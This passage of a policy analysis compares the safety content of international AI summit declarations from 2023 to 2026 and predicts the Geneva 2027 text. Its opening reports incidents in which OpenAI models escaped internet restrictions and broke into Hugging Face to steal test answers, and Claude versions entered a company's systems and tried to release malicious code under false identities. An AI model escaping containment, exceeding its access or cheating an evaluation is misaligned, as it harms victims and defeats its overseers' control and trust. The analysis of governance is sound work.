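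The link between event and text is clearest for November 2026. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explains it in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, OpenAI models bypassed the protections meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. Several versions of Claude, also supposedly without internet access, entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

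France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and called a meeting there because of these incidents. Barrot summoned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to take part. On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. When he announced the Paris declaration on 9 November, Macron wrote in a post quoted by Stanciuc that AI's rapid progress posed real risks to collective security and that people had "already seen" this. In the text on Government.nl, the signatories credit the Security Council meeting, which they cite by date, and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

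Barrot was explaining his own initiative after the fact, and the incidents suited a country with a permanent seat on the Council. Hugging Face is also partly French, so France might have reacted less if the victim had been a company without French ties. But the order of events fits his account, and no earlier declaration has such a well-documented link to a particular incident.

By contrast, Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 came weeks before the Kananaskis summit and nine months before New Delhi, yet neither summit's text mentions biological weapons. A public warning from a developer was evidently not enough to get them mentioned. Hindsight also biases the table's list of events, because people remember the events that a summit later responded to. A fair test would set a rule for choosing events before anyone looks at the declarations, such as including every incident that a developer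 reports to a government.

### Why DeepSeek's release looked like an opportunity

DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit. It performed close to the best American models, and anyone could download it. Investors took it as news about competition, and shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, suffered record losses. Kraus writes that one influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". R1 encouraged countries without a leading developer, because it suggested that a company could catch up with less computing power than people had assumed.

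Governments could have seen the same release as a danger, because the Bletchley warning about open models applied to R1. DeepSeek could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it.

One reason for the difference is that the 2026 incidents had victims. Barrot also said the OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted outside the limits set by their designers, whereas R1 did only what its developer intended. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 had no victims either and still led to calls for a pause. But in 2023 well-known researchers and company heads publicly warned governments that the new models were dangerous, while the most prominent commentators in January 2025 were talking about a race.

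The setting probably mattered too. When R1 appeared, the French organisers had already divided the summit into tracks on innovation, work and the public interest, and speakers could easily fit a cheap open model into them. After the July incidents, the next suitable meeting France controlled was at the Security Council, which deals with threats to peace.

The same event can therefore push two hosts in opposite directions. ChatGPT's success prompted Britain to hold a safety summit. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Kraus connects this to Mistral AI, which raised €105 million in June 2023 and whose co-founders include a former French minister for digital affairs. A count of capability events is a poor predictor unless it also records which government was hosting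 and what it had to gain.

### Comparing the meetings in pairs

The comparisons below each keep something important the same. The percentages are the shares of clauses coded as safety.

| Pair | What stayed the same | Safety | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023; GPAI New Delhi, December 2023 | The models available, many of the governments | 73%, then 17% | Host, forum, China's participation |
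| Paris, February 2025; Paris, November 2026 | Host and president | 26%, then 85% | Incidents, size of meeting, signatories |
| GPAI New Delhi, July 2024; New Delhi, February 2026 | Host and prime minister | 23%, then 0% | American government, forum, three times as many endorsers |
| GPAI Tokyo, November 2022; GPAI New Delhi, December 2023 | Forum, most members | 5%, then 17% | ChatGPT, host, new G7 wording to borrow |
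| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023; G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Members | Detailed list of dangers, then no use of "safety" | Host, several members' governments |

India hosted GPAI's New Delhi meeting six weeks after Britain hosted the Bletchley summit. Governments learned little new about AI in between, so capability events cannot explain much of the gap in safety content between the two declarations. Either the change of host or the change of forum could explain it. GPAI's four declarations, issued under three different hosts, range from 5% to 23% on safety, all well below Bletchley. A GPAI meeting chaired by Britain or a summit on frontier dangers hosted by India would better separate the two explanations, but neither has taken place.

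The change between the two Paris texts is strong evidence against the idea that each country has a fixed position and imposes it whenever it hosts. Macron was president both times, yet his envoy dismissed catastrophic risk as "science fiction" in 2025, and 21 months later France collected signatures on loss of control. The evidence is still consistent with the host setting the subject, if incidents can change what the host wants.

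France also hosted the G7 at Evian in June 2026, three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the leaders' promises on frontier risk there were much weaker. The July incidents may not explain everything that changed by November, because the Evian text, unlike the Paris declaration, needed American agreement.

India's three texts score 17%, 23% and 0%, so the host alone cannot explain the drop in 2026. But without the clauses that count only because they contain the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", the scores are 13%, 5% and 0%, and most of the fall came before Donald Trump returned to office. This narrower measure undervalues the long list of risks in the July 2024 text. The change of forum also matters, because the first two texts came from GPAI members, all of whom had endorsed the OECD principles.

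G7 hosts influenced the choice of topics, such as tourism under Italy, but the move away from safety in 2025 was too widespread for Canada's presidency to explain. Kraus found the same move in other forums. The pledge against election deepfakes that companies made at the 2024 Munich Security Conference expired without a replacement, and in 2025 NATO called some risk "an inherent part of innovation and rapid adoption". Several forums with different hosts moved in the same direction within months, so the shifts probably had a common cause.

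**Before and after ChatGPT.** The number of safety clauses in GPAI's declarations rose from one to four between Tokyo and New Delhi, while the number of opportunity clauses rose from two to ten. If ChatGPT caused these increases, it did so mainly by making ministers more interested in AI in general. India then used that interest to promote AI in farming and access to computing power. Even the increase in safety clauses may be due more to the G7's wording than to ChatGPT.

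### Britain in Seoul and India in Paris

Britain, the co-organiser, influenced the Seoul summit. It shared the negotiating and chairing with South Korea, and the safety network and company commitments continued work that Britain had begun. Safety accounted for 52% of the clauses in the Seoul leaders' declaration, compared with 73% in the Bletchley declaration and 26% in the Paris statement. South Korea had asked to add innovation and inclusivity, so an intermediate share is what one would expect if the host and co-organiser had compromised.

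It is also what one would expect from a summit held only six months after Bletchley, with the same smaller group of leaders and several unfinished projects. South Korea might still have kept safety as one of three goals if it had organised the summit alone, because it had accepted the role on the understanding that this was a safety summit.

India's influence in Paris is harder to detect. French envoys led all five tracks, although India helped lead the governance group and was a founder of the public interest platform. The statement's passages on digital divides and help for developing countries match India's aims, but also those of France, whose organisers had complained that too few countries had a say. The text therefore does not show which country was responsible for them.

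The statement from the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, has seven safety clauses and a reference to the earlier safety commitments. The declaration from the summit India hosted a year later has neither. If India wanted to remove safety altogether, it either did not try or did not succeed in Paris.

In both cases the co-organiser also hosted an adjacent summit, Britain the previous one and India the next. The apparent effect of co-organising may therefore be an effect of the handover. Velasco and colleagues warn that joint hosts can reach a stalemate if they disagree on important issues. The most useful evidence would come from a summit where joint hosts did disagree and the drafts became public.

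### The American position

Before 2025 the United States endorsed texts that emphasised safety heavily, including those from Bletchley and Seoul. Since then it has endorsed the Kananaskis, New Delhi and Evian texts, but not the two Paris declarations or the military text from A Coruña. None of the three endorsed texts goes beyond asking officials to study frontier risks. Of the factors considered here, the US government's position best predicts whether the country will sign.

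Kraus ranks the Trump administration first among the causes of the retreat from safety, but concedes that France began planning its Action Summit and turned against regulation well before the 2024 US election.

The New Delhi declaration is better evidence of American influence, because it omits many of the words that Washington reportedly disliked. Brookings suggests that the American endorsement shows some openness to voluntary cooperation. That may be right, but endorsing a text with no safety clauses is a weak test of that openness.

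The November 2026 declaration suggests that this influence comes from hosts wanting the American signature, which requires a text Washington can accept. A host willing to do without it has more freedom. Macron got the stronger text, but the government with jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it. The two companies did, which partly made up for the loss.

### Who signs

Among the five main declarations, those with fewer signatories tend to have higher safety shares. Nine states had signed the November 2026 text by 10 November, and its safety share is 85%. Counting the EU and similar bodies, 11 signed the Seoul leaders' declaration (52%), 29 signed the Bletchley Declaration at the time (73%), 60 signed the Paris statement (26%) and 92 signed the New Delhi declaration (0%). The one exception to the pattern is that Seoul had fewer signatories than Bletchley but a lower safety share.

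Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings match, compares each text's place in one ordering with its place in the other. Here three texts match exactly and two are one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2:

correlation = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9

A value of 1 would be a perfect match. Of the 120 ways to order five texts, only five (about 4%) would match at least this well by chance. But the result is fragile. If a strict coder lowered the November 2026 share to 67% and left Bletchley's at 73%, the correlation would fall to 0.7, and about 12% of orderings would do as well. Anyone who tests five explanations on five texts also has a good chance of finding one that seems to fit.

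It is also unclear whether a summit's size affects its subject or the reverse, because the host chooses both together. Britain invited few governments because it wanted to talk about frontier models. GPAI had 29 members in 2024, as many as signed the Bletchley Declaration, but its highest safety share was 23%.

Texts from the same summit offer a better comparison, because the host, the date and the state of AI are the same. Smaller groups wrote more specific texts at some summits but not others. They went further on national security at Bletchley and on the Trusted AI Commons in New Delhi. In Seoul, however, the small group of leaders named no specific danger, while the much larger group of ministers named several.

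### Why a regression would not settle it

With enough meetings, a regression could separate these causes by estimating how much the safety share changes with each one while holding the others constant. The comparison so far has only nine coded declarations, four from GPAI and five from other summits, and Geneva would add a tenth.

Ten texts would have seven different hosts, so a regression would need six yes-or-no variables for the host alone. Adding a constant and one coefficient each for the co-organiser, capability events, the American position and the number of signatories would make 11 quantities to estimate from ten texts, and infinitely many sets of estimates would fit equally well.

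One could replace the host's identity with a single score for how much its government cared about safety beforehand. Five predictors and a constant would leave four texts' worth of information for checking the result. Even then, if all five predictors were random numbers, they would on average appear to explain more than half of the variation:

5 predictors ÷ (10 texts − 1) = 0.56

The five predictors together would have to explain about 89% of the variation to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per predictor, which here means 50 summits. At one summit a year, that would take decades.

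Some problems would remain even with more summits. The texts are not independent, since diplomats copy phrases from one to the next, and two Paris texts share a president and many officials. The effect of each cause also depends on the others. If ChatGPT pushed Britain one way and France the other, the regression would need extra terms for each combination of host and event, and so even more summits. Comparing a few cases closely, including their drafts where possible, is a better use of the evidence.

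### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit has not yet produced a text, so predictions about it can be written down in advance. The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page from Switzerland's communications office, BAKOM. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are using AI "as a driver for prosperity and progress for all" and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

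Switzerland stated its preferences well before any drafting. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, attended Bletchley and the 2025 Paris summit, where he expressed interest in hosting. In June 2025 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, said that a summit would let it highlight international law and fundamental rights, and strengthen Switzerland's position as a centre of research. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats to recognise, and said Switzerland would stress developing countries' participation in AI.

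Switzerland also has a treaty to promote, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who led the negotiations on it among 55 countries, drew attention to it in *From New Delhi to Geneva*. The Biden administration signed the convention in 2024, so a reference to it in Geneva would show how much of its predecessor's position the present US administration is prepared to accept.

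The Swiss Federal Council set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026, in its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, yet neither of the Council's two priorities mentions a particular danger. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to carry out the plans. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of organising the summit at nearly 6 million francs and reports that sponsors may not influence the official agenda or the political results.

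Outside groups are already offering advice. Participants in an April 2026 consultation, reported in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), saw Switzerland's advantage as being a trusted convener and wanted practical tools that would remain useful after the summit. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* promised recommendations for the Swiss hosts and a record of which earlier summit commitments were kept. Such a record could do part of a secretariat's job, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to put an unkept commitment back on the agenda.

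**Handover.** Switzerland worked closely with India to prepare its bid, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). It also intends to work with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Oxford paper similarly proposes that three successive hosts plan together, but it also proposes a core group of leading AI countries to protect the agenda on advanced AI. Without that group, cooperation among India, Switzerland and the Emirates could just as easily continue the New Delhi agenda.

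The Indian news agency ANI reported in *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) that ITU and other UN partners would co-host the summit. ICTjournal lists only Swiss federal departments as organisers, led by the transport and communications ministry. ITU may turn out to be a partner for side events rather than a co-organiser. The summit still has close links to ITU's AI for Good, which Switzerland co-convenes. Rösti spoke about the summit at the opening of AI for Good, and Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026) places that event at Palexpo also.

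The predictions below use numerical ranges so that they can fail. The ranges are rough judgements based on the earlier texts.

| Explanation | Prediction for the Geneva text | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Innovation and trust in balance, with rights, international law and access; 25% to 50% of clauses on safety | No mention of rights, or one theme crowding out the other |
| Co-organiser, if ITU is one | More on skills, technical standards and the SDGs than the Swiss priorities suggest | None of ITU's subjects |
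| Capability events | After a serious new incident, named dangers such as loss of control, and over 50% on safety | An incident in spring 2027, but only general words about safe use |
| American position | If Washington signs, voluntary measures and under 25% on safety | An American signature under firm promises on testing |
| Who signs | With more than 60 endorsers, weak verbs and few named dangers | A long list of endorsers under firm, specific promises |

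Several of these predictions overlap. A vague, balanced text with 80 endorsers and an American signature would fit explanations based on the host, the American position and the number of signatories, so observers would learn very little from it. An incident shortly before the summit would be more informative if it came early enough to affect the text. The Paris statement of 2025 was final six days before that summit opened, and the New Delhi text was final at least nine days before the leaders met, so an incident after about 12 June 2027 would probably come too late.

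The most informative outcome would be two texts, a general one for everyone and a narrower one on frontier models for those willing to sign it. Both would have the same host, date and known incidents, so any difference in their promises would have to come from their subjects or signatories. If Switzerland also published its first drafts, readers could see which promises each group had removed.
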